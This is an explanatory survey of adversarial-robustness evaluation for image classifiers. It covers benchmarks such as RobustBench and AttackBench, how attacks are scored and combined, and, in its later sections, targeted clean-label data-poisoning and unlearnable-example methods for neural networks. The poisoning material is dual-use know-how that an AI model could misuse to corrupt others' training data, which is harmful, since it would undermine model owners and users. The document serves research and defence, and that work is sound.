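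Much of the difficulty had little to do with security. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version does not have. But the agents also failed at the step that matters most for adaptive attacks. The best agent never found a correct remedy when gradients existed but pointed in useless directions. In one case, it wrote a stand-in gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels, which has nothing to do with what the defence computes. Giving agents the published paper describing a successful attack on a defence did not help much.

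These scores are from March 2025 and are a poor guide to current agents, which are far better at long programming tasks. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. If an agent could reliably design adaptive attacks at that price, anyone could run it on every new defence, which would remove much of the practical difference between fixed and adaptive tests.

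## How are attacks and defences ranked?

A ranking of defences is only as reliable as the attacks used to test them, and a ranking of attacks depends on the code, settings and number of queries each attack gets. DeepSec, a testing platform from 2019, was an early example of how such comparisons can go wrong. It ran 16 attacks against 13 defended models and computed 12 metrics. Carlini published a critique the same year, which Cinà and colleagues cite for flaws in DeepSec's attack code. They warn that an attack that no longer matches its original version can lead to misleading conclusions. They also object that DeepSec used one arbitrary distortion limit and that none of its metrics could rank the attacks.

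### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, rank defended image classifiers on public leaderboards. They accept a model only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- Its output does not depend on chance.
- It does not run an optimisation loop to classify an image.

These conditions roughly match the shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients of the previous section. Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside the rules mostly hinder gradient attacks without making a model much more robust, except for some that come with a proof of robustness. They think a standard attack can usually estimate robustness accurately for defences within the rules, so they don't need to design an adaptive attack for every model.

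RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack at one fixed ε. For each setting, the table shows the most robust model in RobustBench's downloadable collection on 22 May 2026. The full leaderboards contain a few more models.

| Images | Distortion limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
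| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The CIFAR-10 model with 73.71% also led the full L∞ leaderboard on 2 April 2026. It is a very large network from 2024, trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. The model from Mądry's group ranked 79th with 44.04%, and an undefended network scored 0%. The ImageNet leader is a large vision transformer from the MIMIR project.

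Few researchers seem to have submitted models recently. *VanillaBench* (July 2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, counts 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 L∞ leaderboard, none published after 2024. The top entry is therefore the best model submitted, and a better one may exist.

Researchers could also tune a defence to withstand AutoAttack specifically. To guard against this, Croce and colleagues accept results from adaptive attacks and rank each model by its lowest known accuracy. This rule decides first place on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L∞ leaderboard. MeanSparse, a defence that modifies the leading model after training, has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. It ranks second because APGD with a stand-in gradient (the BPDA method) reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. Another model would rank fourth with its 71.28% under AutoAttack, but it ranks 16th because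 adversarial examples transferred from the network it was built on reduced its accuracy to 64.20%.

Only four of the 98 models have a lowest known accuracy more than one percentage point below AutoAttack's figure. This may be because AutoAttack is accurate for models that follow the rules, or because few people have tried to attack the other 94 individually.

### An optimality score for attacks

AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, ranks attacks instead of defences. It allows each attack 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 steps with one forward and one backward pass each. A wrapper around the model counts the queries and records the closest adversarial example found, even if the attack returns a worse one. Once an attack has used its 2,000 queries, the wrapper returns the correct label and zero gradients, so the attack can keep running but makes no further progress.

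A fixed-budget attack does not search for the smallest distortion, so AttackBench runs it at ten values of ε. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has an upper and a lower bound, then narrows the gap by binary search. The ten runs share the 2,000 queries, about 200 each.

To see how the scoring works, take four images that a model classifies correctly and two attacks, A and B, that need these distortions to fool it:

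| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The last column describes an imaginary attack that always matches the better of A and B. AttackBench builds this column from all the attacks it has tested and uses it to estimate the best possible result. Here, the imaginary attack fools the model on every image once ε reaches 0.8, so the comparison stops at $\varepsilon_0=0.8$.

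An attack's total is the sum of the amounts by which its distances fall below 0.8. The total is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.2 for attack A, 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 1.3 for attack B, and 1.4 for the imaginary attack. The optimality score is the attack's total divided by the imaginary attack's total, which is 1.2/1.4 = 0.857 for A and 1.3/1.4 = 0.929 for B.

Cinà and colleagues define the score through the area under the robustness curve:

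$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_\star(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}$$

Here $\rho(0)$ is the accuracy on unaltered images, $\rho_a$ is the curve that attack $a$ produces, and $\rho_\star$ is the curve of the imaginary attack. (The paper prints $\rho(\varepsilon_0)$ instead of $\rho(0)$, apparently by mistake.) The area under a curve equals the attack's average distortion, with any distortion above $\varepsilon_0$ counted as $\varepsilon_0$. This area is 0.5 for A and 0.45 for the imaginary attack, so A's score is again (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.45) = 0.857. The ranking orders attacks by their average score over several models.

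A comparison at a single ε could favour either attack. At ε = 0.25, A fools the model on one image and B on none, so accuracy is 75% under A and 100% under B. At ε = 0.55, accuracy is 50% under A and 25% under B. The ranking also depends on which older summary figure is used. B has the smaller median distortion (0.4 against 0.5), but A has the smaller mean (0.5 against 0.525).

B gets a higher optimality score partly because of the cut-off at 0.8. B's distortion of 1.0 on the fourth image counts as 0.8, the same as A's. If B had failed on that image, its score would still be 0.929. Because failures on the hardest images barely lower an attack's score, the success rate that AttackBench reports beside each score is worth checking.

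### The leading attacks

Cinà and colleagues took their 102 implementations from six software libraries and from the code of the attacks' inventors. They ran all of them on five CIFAR-10 models and a selection of 35 on four ImageNet models. They give the total as 815 experiments, but their own breakdown of 510 for CIFAR-10 and 140 for ImageNet adds up to 650. Nearly all attacks used their default settings, and all were untargeted. (Targeted APGD tries several target classes and keeps the best result.)

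| Norm | CIFAR-10: first | CIFAR-10: second | ImageNet: first |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero (98.4%) | FMN (85.3%) | σ-zero |
| L1 | PDPGD (93.2%) | APGD (90.9%) | APGD |
| L2 | DDN (92.9%) | APGD (92.9%) | DDN |
| L∞ | Targeted APGD (97.6%) | APGD (97.5%) | Targeted APGD |

APGD ranks near the top even though Croce and Hein designed it for a fixed ε and AttackBench had to split APGD's queries between ten runs. The repeated runs take time, and on ImageNet under L1, APGD took three times as long as PDPGD and scored only 0.7 points higher.

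L0 is the only norm with a clear winner. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, DDN and APGD are tied, and the choice of test models decides which one looks better:

| CIFAR-10 model | DDN | APGD | ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.9% |
| Certified defence | 88.7% | 81.1% | 82.8% |
| Adversarially trained, to resist unseen attacks | 97.9% | 96.6% | 62.5% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 83.2% | 92.8% | 37.6% |
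| Adversarially trained, with extra data | 96.6% | 96.0% | 98.4% |

DDN would lead APGD by 2.4 points without the k-Winners-Take-All model, but APGD would lead by 1.9 without the certified model. ALMA beat both on two of the five models but did so badly on two others that its average is far lower. Someone testing one ordinary adversarially trained network could reasonably prefer ALMA to the attacks ranked above it.

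Two of the benchmark's authors also worked on attacks that lead it, Cinà on σ-zero (L0) and Rony on DDN (L2). This is a reason for some caution, although the code is public and other groups' attacks lead under L1 and L∞.

### The same attack in different libraries

The choice of software can matter more than the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10 under L1, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% with the version in ART, a widely used library. ART restarts the attack five times by default, while the original code runs it once. The restarts used up queries at the same ε, so the search reached AttackBench's query limit before trying smaller values. ART's version is therefore not necessarily faulty, and the restarts might have helped with many more queries.

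A similar gap appeared on ImageNet, in the opposite direction. APGD's original code scored 36.2% under L2 and 39.1% under L∞, while the version in AdvLib, a library that Rony co-wrote, scored 95.9% and 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues point out that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default and the original uses cross-entropy. The loss probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because on CIFAR-10 under L2 the original code slightly outscored AdvLib's, 92.9% to 90.8%.

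Smaller differences in code also affect how many queries an attack uses. Some versions of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them. This takes two backward passes instead of the one needed to compute the gradient of the difference directly, so these versions complete fewer steps with the same number of queries.

Some of AttackBench's figures for failed attacks look wrong. In the L2 test on the undefended CIFAR-10 model, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes. Its success rate was 5.2%, the share of images the model already mislabels. An attack that finds nothing should score 0%, but the table lists 66.2%. A fault in how the benchmark handles failures would hardly affect the leading attacks, which succeeded on nearly every image, but it does make the lower part of the ranking less reliable.

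### Why the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack ranks so low

On CIFAR-10, the L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack scored 62.5%, one of the five worst results for that norm. FGSM, which takes only one gradient step, scored slightly higher, at 62.9%, when AttackBench searched for the best ε.

The limit of 2,000 queries explains much of this. With the usual 10,000 steps, a run for one value of the weight $c$ needs 20,000 queries. Cinà and colleagues therefore shortened the attack so that the optimisation and the search for $c$ together fitted within the limit.

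The 1,000-step limit affects the L∞ version most because this version lowers its threshold $\tau$ from 1 by only 10% at a time. Reaching 8/255 takes about 33 reductions, which leaves about 30 steps for each, assuming the first value of $c$ always works. Library versions differ in their details, but an attack on this schedule is likely to run out of queries while $\tau$ is still too high. AdvLib's version fooled one adversarially trained model on every image but scored only 0.6%, so nearly all of its distortions must have been very large.

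The L2 version has no threshold to lower, and under the same limit AdvLib's code scored 96.0% on the undefended model. The ranking is good evidence that the L∞ version is a poor choice for someone with 2,000 queries per image. It does not show how small the distortions would be with as much computation as Carlini and Wagner originally used.

### Choosing a team of attacks

No attack in AttackBench scored 100%, so different attacks must find the smallest distortion on different images. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis and colleagues, July 2026) looks for the best combination of attacks for a given total number of queries.

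Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including σ-zero, DDN, FMN, ALMA and PDPGD. Each can also target one of the nine most likely wrong classes, and most can restart from five random points. Each run can use up to 1,000 queries. By a rough count, the L2 pool alone has 95 runs, so running all of it would take up to 95,000 queries per image.

Scionis and colleagues choose from this pool with a greedy procedure:

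1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. Consider every way of raising one attack's allowance to a higher multiple of 100.
3. For each option, divide the gain in average optimality by the number of extra queries.
4. Make the change with the highest ratio.
5. Repeat until no option fits the total or improves the score.

The procedure is a practical shortcut that does not guarantee the best set of attacks, as attacks A and B from the four-image example show. Suppose A reaches its distortions after 400 queries and B after 500, and neither finds anything earlier. A gains 0.857/400 = 0.0021 per query and B gains 0.929/500 = 0.0019, so the procedure picks A first. With a total of 900 queries, it then adds B, and together they score 1. With a total of 500, only 100 queries remain after A, which is too few for B, so the score stays at 0.857. Spending all 500 queries on B would have given 0.929.

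The pool also includes APGD-min, a new version of APGD that looks for the smallest distortion directly. In AttackBench, APGD had to restart for each value of ε. APGD-min adjusts ε during a single run, much as FMN does, and its step size grows and shrinks with ε.

The selected teams differ by norm. σ-zero gets most of the queries under L0, and APGD-min gets most under L1. The L2 team consists of ALMA, APGD-min and PDGD, a relative of PDPGD. DDN, AttackBench's leader under L2, gets no queries. The two studies used different models, but DDN could be left out even on the same models, because an attack adds little to a team whose other members already find equally small distortions.

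### Comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues chose their teams of attacks using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. They used 1,000 images per model and built teams with totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Average optimality on the new models was within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the original 17, so the choice of attacks does not seem overfitted.

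AutoAttack gives the accuracy at only one ε per run, so its robustness curve was estimated by running it at ten values of ε and joining the results with straight lines. The table compares AutoAttack with the 12,000-query teams on the 13 new models. A "match" means the team did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean optimality, AutoAttack | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
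| Mean optimality, team | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Models matched or beaten, whole curve | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Models matched or beaten, standard ε | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Mean accuracy left at standard ε, team minus AutoAttack | −0.6 points | −1.5 points | +0.2 points |

The comparison over the whole curve somewhat favours the teams. Their own pool of attacks defines what counts as optimal, and the straight lines may not match AutoAttack's actual results between the ten values. The comparison at the standard ε avoids both problems. There, the teams have a real advantage under L2, a smaller one under L1 and a slight disadvantage under L∞, the norm that most RobustBench leaderboards use.

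Query counts are harder to compare because AutoAttack stops working on an image once it has fooled the model, so it needs few queries for weak models and many for robust ones. Under L∞, it used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image across the 13 models. A 12,000-query team always uses more queries than one AutoAttack run, but it gives the whole curve rather than one point. The smaller 4,000-query team matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard ε on all 13 models under L2, but on only two under L1.

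The teams are nested, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and add more only if necessary. Extra queries can only lower a model's curve or leave it unchanged. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the new defence will also rank lower in the full test, and the evaluator can stop. This ranking is certain only for these attacks, since a stronger attack might still lower the established defence's curve.

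### Ranking defences without choosing ε

RobustBench's ranking of defences depends on its choice of ε, the perturbation limit. When Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's ranking at different values of ε, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places under L∞. Some movement is unavoidable, because the ranking mostly reflects ordinary accuracy when ε is very small. When ε is very large, nearly every model's accuracy under attack is close to 0%, so a few images can change the order.

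Their alternative, the Defense Optimality Index, compares whole robustness curves. For each image, it takes the largest minimum distortion among all the defences. Together, these values describe an imaginary defence that is as robust on each image as the best real defence for that image. A real defence's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the imaginary defence's curve.

The numbers from the four-image example can also serve as the minimum distortions of two defences, where larger is better. Defence A has 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and defence B has 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. The imaginary defence has 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, with an average of 0.575. The averages for A and B are 0.5 and 0.525, so their indices are 0.870 and 0.913.

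Because the area under a full curve is the average minimum distortion, the index ranks defences by that average. The imaginary defence only sets the scale, so adding a new defence to the comparison can lower the existing defences' indices but cannot change their order.

Using the whole curve changes which CIFAR-10 model ranks first. At the standard L∞ limit of 8/255, the models by Cui et al. and Wang et al. kept 67.9% and 67.8% accuracy under the 12,000-query team, and one by Gowal et al. kept 66.7%. Over the whole curve, the Gowal model comes first with an index of 87.7%, and the other two have 83.8% and 83.7%. It must be more accurate than they are at some other distortions, most likely larger ones. Whether that makes it the better defence depends on which distortions matter in practice.

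The choice of norm matters even more. The table shows how the top defence under each norm ranks among the 20 CIFAR-10 defences under all four norms.

| Norm used in the winner's training | Rank under L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| L2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| L∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |

The top model under each norm had been trained against that norm. The models trained against L1 and L2 changes also did well under each other's norm and under L0, while the top L0 and L∞ models did poorly under all the other norms. A high rank on an L∞ leaderboard is therefore little evidence of robustness to sparse changes. Ranks were more consistent on ImageNet, where three models by Singh and colleagues were in the top four under every norm.

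### Optimality depends on the pool

AttackBench and *Adversarial Frontiers* both measure an attack's optimality against the best result in their own pool of attacks. The true minimum distortion is unknown for networks of this size, so an attack that scores 99% can still produce distortions far above the minimum if every attack in the pool misses the same adversarial examples.

Adding a new attack can even reverse the order of two old ones. Suppose a third attack needs distortions of only 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 on the four images. The comparison now stops at 0.3. Attack A needs less than that on only one image, by 0.1, and attack B on none. The new attack's margins below 0.3 add up to 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.4, so A's score falls from 0.857 to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and B's from 0.929 to 0, which puts A ahead of B.

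Neither benchmark adapts its attacks to a particular defence, which matters most when a defence masks its gradients. AttackBench includes one such defence, a k-Winners-Take-All model. AdvLib's version of APGD scored 95.8% on it under L2, which means only that APGD came close to the best of the other standard attacks. On a similar model, an adaptive attack had found far more adversarial examples than standard attacks did.

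Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only white-box gradient attacks and cannot faithfully test defences that mask gradients or contain steps without a useful derivative. AutoAttack partly avoids this problem because it includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients. The new ensembles could also include such attacks, since the method needs only a distortion for each image and a way to measure the computation used. For now, an evaluator who suspects gradient masking would do better to run Square Attack as well.

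## How does the problem change when the altered data are used for training?

Poisoning changes the training data but not the test images. An attacker may want the model to misclassify one particular test image or to do badly on every image. Tools that protect photographs (Fawkes) and artwork (Glaze and Nightshade) build on related methods.

### One optimisation inside another

An attack on a finished model searches for a change $\delta$ while the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. In poisoning, the weights depend on $\delta$, because the victim trains on the altered data. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write the version with a single target image $x_t$ as a two-level (or bilevel) problem:

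$$\min_{\delta\in S}\ \ell\big(\theta^\star(\delta),\,x_t,\,y_{\mathrm{adv}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^\star(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

The poisoner wants the trained model to give the target the label $y_{\mathrm{adv}}$. The set $S$ lets the poisoner change $P$ of the $N$ training images, each by at most $\varepsilon$ under L∞. The labels $y_i$ stay correct, so a person who checks the data sees ordinary images with the right labels. Researchers call this a clean-label attack.

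Suppose a model labels an image "day" if its brightness is above a threshold $w$, and "night" otherwise. Training chooses the $w$ with the smallest sum of squared distances to the brightness of six training images: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. This $w$ is their average, 0.5, so a test image with a brightness of 0.53 gets the label "day".

An attack on the finished model has to darken that image by just over 0.03. A poisoner instead has to raise the threshold $w$ above 0.53. Brightening one of the six training images raises $w$ by a sixth of that amount, so the poisoner must brighten one image by just over 0.18, or all six by just over 0.03.

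The influence of one sixth comes from a formula for the trained model, and deep networks have no such formula. To find out how well a set of changes works, the poisoner has to train a network on the altered data, which can take around 100,000 weight updates even for CIFAR-10, whereas a step of an ordinary attack needs one forward and one backward pass. The poisoner also can't know the victim's random starting weights or the order of the training images, so the changes have to work across many possible training runs.

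Adversarial training also puts one optimisation inside another, but both levels use the same loss. Danskin's theorem then allows the outer gradient to be computed without accounting for how the inner solution changes. In targeted poisoning, the two levels have different losses, and the poisoner needs to know how the trained weights change when the data are altered.

### Differentiating through training

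One way to calculate this shift uses the fact that the gradient of the training loss $L$ is zero at the end of perfect training. If a training image changes slightly, the weights must move so that the gradient stays zero, which gives

$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{dx_i}=-\big(\nabla_\theta^2L\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_{x_i}\nabla_\theta L$$

In the brightness example, with half the sum of squares as the loss, the second derivative is 6 and the mixed derivative is −1, so the result is again 1/6. For a network with $p$ weights, the matrix of second derivatives has $p^2$ entries, so with 450,000 weights it would fill about 800 gigabytes. The formula also requires training to reach an exact minimum, but network training usually stops earlier.

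Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, differentiate through the training steps instead. They train for a limited number of steps, 60 to 200 in most of their experiments, then go through the steps in reverse. They recover earlier weights by undoing each update, because storing the weights from every step would take too much memory.

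Stopping early loses some accuracy. In the brightness example, with a step size of 0.05, the derivative after $k$ training steps is $(1-0.7^k)/6$. It reaches about half of its full value after two steps and 97% after ten.

The method worked on small models. On a spam dataset, it raised the error of linear classifiers to as much as 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data. With less than 6% poison, it nearly doubled the error of a linear classifier on MNIST. The poisons started as copies of training examples with a wrong label, so these were not clean-label attacks. Against a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights, ten poisons among 1,000 training digits hardly raised the error. Muñoz-González and his co-authors suggested that deep networks might be more resistant, but they called the experiment a proof of concept.

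Two-level problems still take a lot of computation to solve. In *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) keep the formula with second derivatives but approximate its large matrix by two small ones per layer. They ran this on models up to the size of BERT, a language model from 2018. The best-known poisoning attacks on deep networks used shortcuts that need less computation.

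### Poison Frogs: matching features

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, leave training out of the optimisation. They start from a base image $b$, such as a dog, and a target $t$, such as a fish. With $\phi(x)$ for the features a fixed network computes just before its final layer, the poison is the solution of

$$\min_{x}\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

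Writing $\delta=x-b$ and dividing by $\beta$ makes the relation to the penalty form clear:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2+\tfrac1\beta\,\|\phi(b+\delta)-\phi(t)\|_2^2\qquad\text{beside}\qquad \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p+c\,f(x+\delta)$$

The weight $1/\beta$ corresponds to $c$, and the distance between features replaces the loss on the label. Each step of the solver moves the image down the gradient of the feature term, then takes a weighted average of the result and the base image. If the base image's weight is 0.2, a pixel that is 0.5 in the base image and 0.6 after the gradient step becomes 0.58.

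The finished poison looks like a dog and has the label "dog", but its features are those of the fish. When the victim retrains the final layer, the decision boundary has to move to put the poison among the dogs, and the fish usually ends up on the same side.

When only the final layer was retrained, the attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials with one poisoned image among 1,801 training images. Average accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2%. The attack still succeeded every time when each pixel could change by at most two brightness steps. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the setting was unusually favourable to the attack because the final layer had 2,048 weights and could fit every training image exactly.

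A single poison failed when the victim retrained every layer. Retraining changed the earlier layers so that the poison's features moved back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. On CIFAR-10, an attack using 50 poisons, each with 30% of the target image blended in, succeeded about 60% of the time. Blending alters an image a lot by the standards of adversarial examples. A pixel of 0.5 in the base and 0.9 in the target becomes 0.62, a change of about 31 brightness steps.

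### MetaPoison: looking two steps ahead

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, return to the two-level problem but unroll only two training steps:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0,\delta),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1,\delta),\qquad \delta\leftarrow\Pi\big(\delta-\eta\,\nabla_\delta f(\theta_2,x_t)\big)$$

The outer loss $f$ is the margin loss that did best in Carlini and Wagner's tests, applied here to an unaltered image. In the brightness example, two steps gave a derivative with the right sign but half the true size. That would be enough for an attack that relies mainly on the direction, although the same accuracy isn't guaranteed for deep networks.

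Poisons made with one surrogate model worked on that model's weights but failed on newly trained networks. MetaPoison therefore averages the loss over 24 surrogates at different stages of training and restarts each from random weights when its training ends.

The attack was the first clean-label poisoning method to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. With 1% of CIFAR-10 altered, it succeeded in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the network and the classes. The feature-matching attack never succeeded in the same setting. With 0.5% of the data altered, poisons made with surrogates of a single network type also worked more than 15% of the time on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose network type and training method are hidden from users.

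MetaPoison can also be used to alter training images of one class, such as birds, so that the model fails to recognise a particular new image of that class. People might alter their own photographs in a similar way to avoid being identified later. The attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of tests, but it altered 10% of CIFAR-10, which is as many images as the dataset has in a whole class.

### Witches' Brew: matching gradients

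If poisoners could put the target itself into the training set with the wrong label, each training step would lower the loss they care about. Geiping and colleagues make correctly labelled images imitate that effect. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss on the target with the wrong label, with respect to the weights, and $g_p$ the summed gradient on the poisons with their correct labels. The attack minimises

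$$1-\frac{g_t\cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|_2\,\|g_p\|_2}$$

Suppose a model has two weights and $g_t$ is (3, 4). If $g_p$ is (4, −3), the two vectors are at right angles, the objective is 1, and a small training step on the poisons barely changes the target's loss. If changing the poisons turns $g_p$ into (4, 3), the objective falls to 0.04, and the same step also moves the model towards giving the target the wrong label.

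The attack takes its gradients from one fixed, already trained network, so it needs neither unrolled steps nor an ensemble. Geiping and colleagues prove that the method works if the gradients stay aligned throughout the victim's training and the training steps are small enough. The attack aligns them at only one set of weights, so the evidence that it works at other weights is experimental. Geiping and colleagues measured a positive average alignment in every epoch of a poisoned training run.

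The table sets the main results beside those of the earlier attacks.

| Attack | Victim's training | Images altered | Size of change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | Final layer, two ImageNet classes | 1 of 1,801 | 2/255 | 100% |
| Poison Frogs | All layers, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 30% blend plus further changes | About 60% |
| MetaPoison | From scratch, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 8/255 plus a colour shift | 40–90% |
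| Witches' Brew | From scratch, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 16/255 | 90% |
| Witches' Brew | From scratch, ImageNet | 0.05% | 8/255 | 80% |

The settings in this table differ too much to rank the methods from it alone. In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a common image network, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, MetaPoison 42.5% and feature matching 1.25%, but the comparison used only ten pairs of poisons and targets. On a separate benchmark with 100 cases and a limit of 8/255, gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time on a ResNet-18 and 8% on VGG11, an older network. Making the poisons with six surrogates of three types raised the VGG11 figure to 35%.

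The saving in computation made it possible to poison ImageNet. The poisoning took less than four GPU hours, while Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU days.

Filters that look for unusual training images did little better than guessing, because the poisons' features resemble those of clean images. Differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the effect of any single example, weakened the attack. But reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered the network's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points.

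### Unlearnable examples: lowering the training loss

Someone who publishes images may want to make them useless for training. The outer goal is then a high loss on all clean test images. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, replace this goal with a much easier one:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\delta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

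Noise that lowers the training loss can stop a model from learning useful features, because a model learns from its errors. The gradient of the cross-entropy contains the factor $F_y-1$, which is −0.341 when the true class has a probability $F_y$ of 0.659 and −0.001 when it has 0.999. If the noise alone is enough to predict the right label, little error remains from which the model can learn what a cat looks like. It learns the noise as a shortcut, which clean test images don't contain.

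Both levels minimise the same loss, so the method can alternate between them without differentiating through training. It trains a surrogate model for a few steps, runs PGD with the sign reversed so that each step lowers the loss, and repeats until the surrogate makes almost no errors. The noise can differ for each image or be the same for a whole class.

Huang and colleagues altered all the training images with $\varepsilon=8/255$. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images after training on either the original or the altered data.

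| Noise | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different for each image | 94.8% → 19.9% | 71.0% → 14.8% | 60.4% → 12.2% |
| One pattern per class | 95.0% → 16.4% | 70.5% → 4.0% | 76.5% → 2.7% |

The effect nearly disappears if some of the data stay clean. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with noise added to 80% of the images reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for one trained on the clean 20% alone. The altered images therefore added little, which may be all their owners want, but they did not stop the network from learning from the clean images.

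Protection also worked when only one class was altered. When Huang and colleagues altered only the birds, the network misclassified most clean birds but classified the rest about as well as before. In a test with photographs of 10,575 people, they altered the pictures of 50. The trained model recognised clean photographs of those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for the others. It could still tell fairly well whether two photographs of people in the protected group showed the same person, because it had learned general facial features from the other people's clean training photographs.

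### Adversarial examples as poisons

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, raise the loss instead. They run an ordinary attack on a fixed, already trained model and publish the adversarial examples with their original labels. Networks trained on these images could not classify natural ones, and the method protected a published dataset substantially better than earlier poisons.

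Huang and colleagues had tried the same idea and rejected it because networks still learned well from images whose noise was made separately for each image with 20 steps of PGD. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, attribute the disagreement to the number of steps, since 250 PGD steps do produce an effective poison. An attack on a trained model succeeds as soon as the predicted label changes, which can happen within a few steps. A poison has to contain features strong enough for a new network to learn from, and the extra steps may strengthen them. The two results come from different papers, though, so other settings may have contributed.

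A second experiment by Fowl and colleagues supports this explanation. When they relabelled the adversarial examples with the wrong classes that the attack had produced, the images became useful for training. A cat image that an attack has caused a network to classify as a dog seems to contain real dog features that people can't see. Training on that image with the label "cat" teaches a network to associate those features with cats.

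### Why a linear model can make the noise

A faint pattern can be a strong signal if it covers the whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a pattern might raise or lower each by 8/255. If a linear score has weights of ±1 whose signs match the pattern, adding the pattern raises the score by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. If those signs are random, a plain grey image with every value at 0.5 would typically shift the score by only about 28 in either direction. A linear model can therefore identify a class from such a pattern without learning anything about shapes.

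Liu and colleagues use this to avoid deep surrogates. They train a linear classifier on the clean images, then search for noise from which this classifier can predict the label, while the image with the noise subtracted gives it as little information as possible about the label. The method took less than one GPU minute for CIFAR-10, compared with more than 15 GPU hours for a method based on deep networks. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images reached 12.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on CIFAR-100, close to chance on both.

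They also found that deep networks behave more like linear models after training on unlearnable examples, including those made by older methods not designed to have this effect. They suggest this may be why unlearnable examples work. The evidence is consistent with this, but the change could also be a side effect of learning a simple shortcut.

### What a trainer can do about it

In an ordinary attack, the attacker sees the finished model and responds to it. With unlearnable examples, the owner of the images has to act first and can't change them after publishing. Anyone who collects the images can then try different training methods until one works.

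Some countermeasures are very simple. Liu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with Huang's noise and got 24.8% accuracy with standard augmentation (random crops and flips). Adding greyscale conversion raised accuracy to 89.2%, about the same as with greyscale conversion on clean data, so the noise must have relied heavily on colour. Liu and colleagues report that their own noise remains effective across the augmentations they tried.

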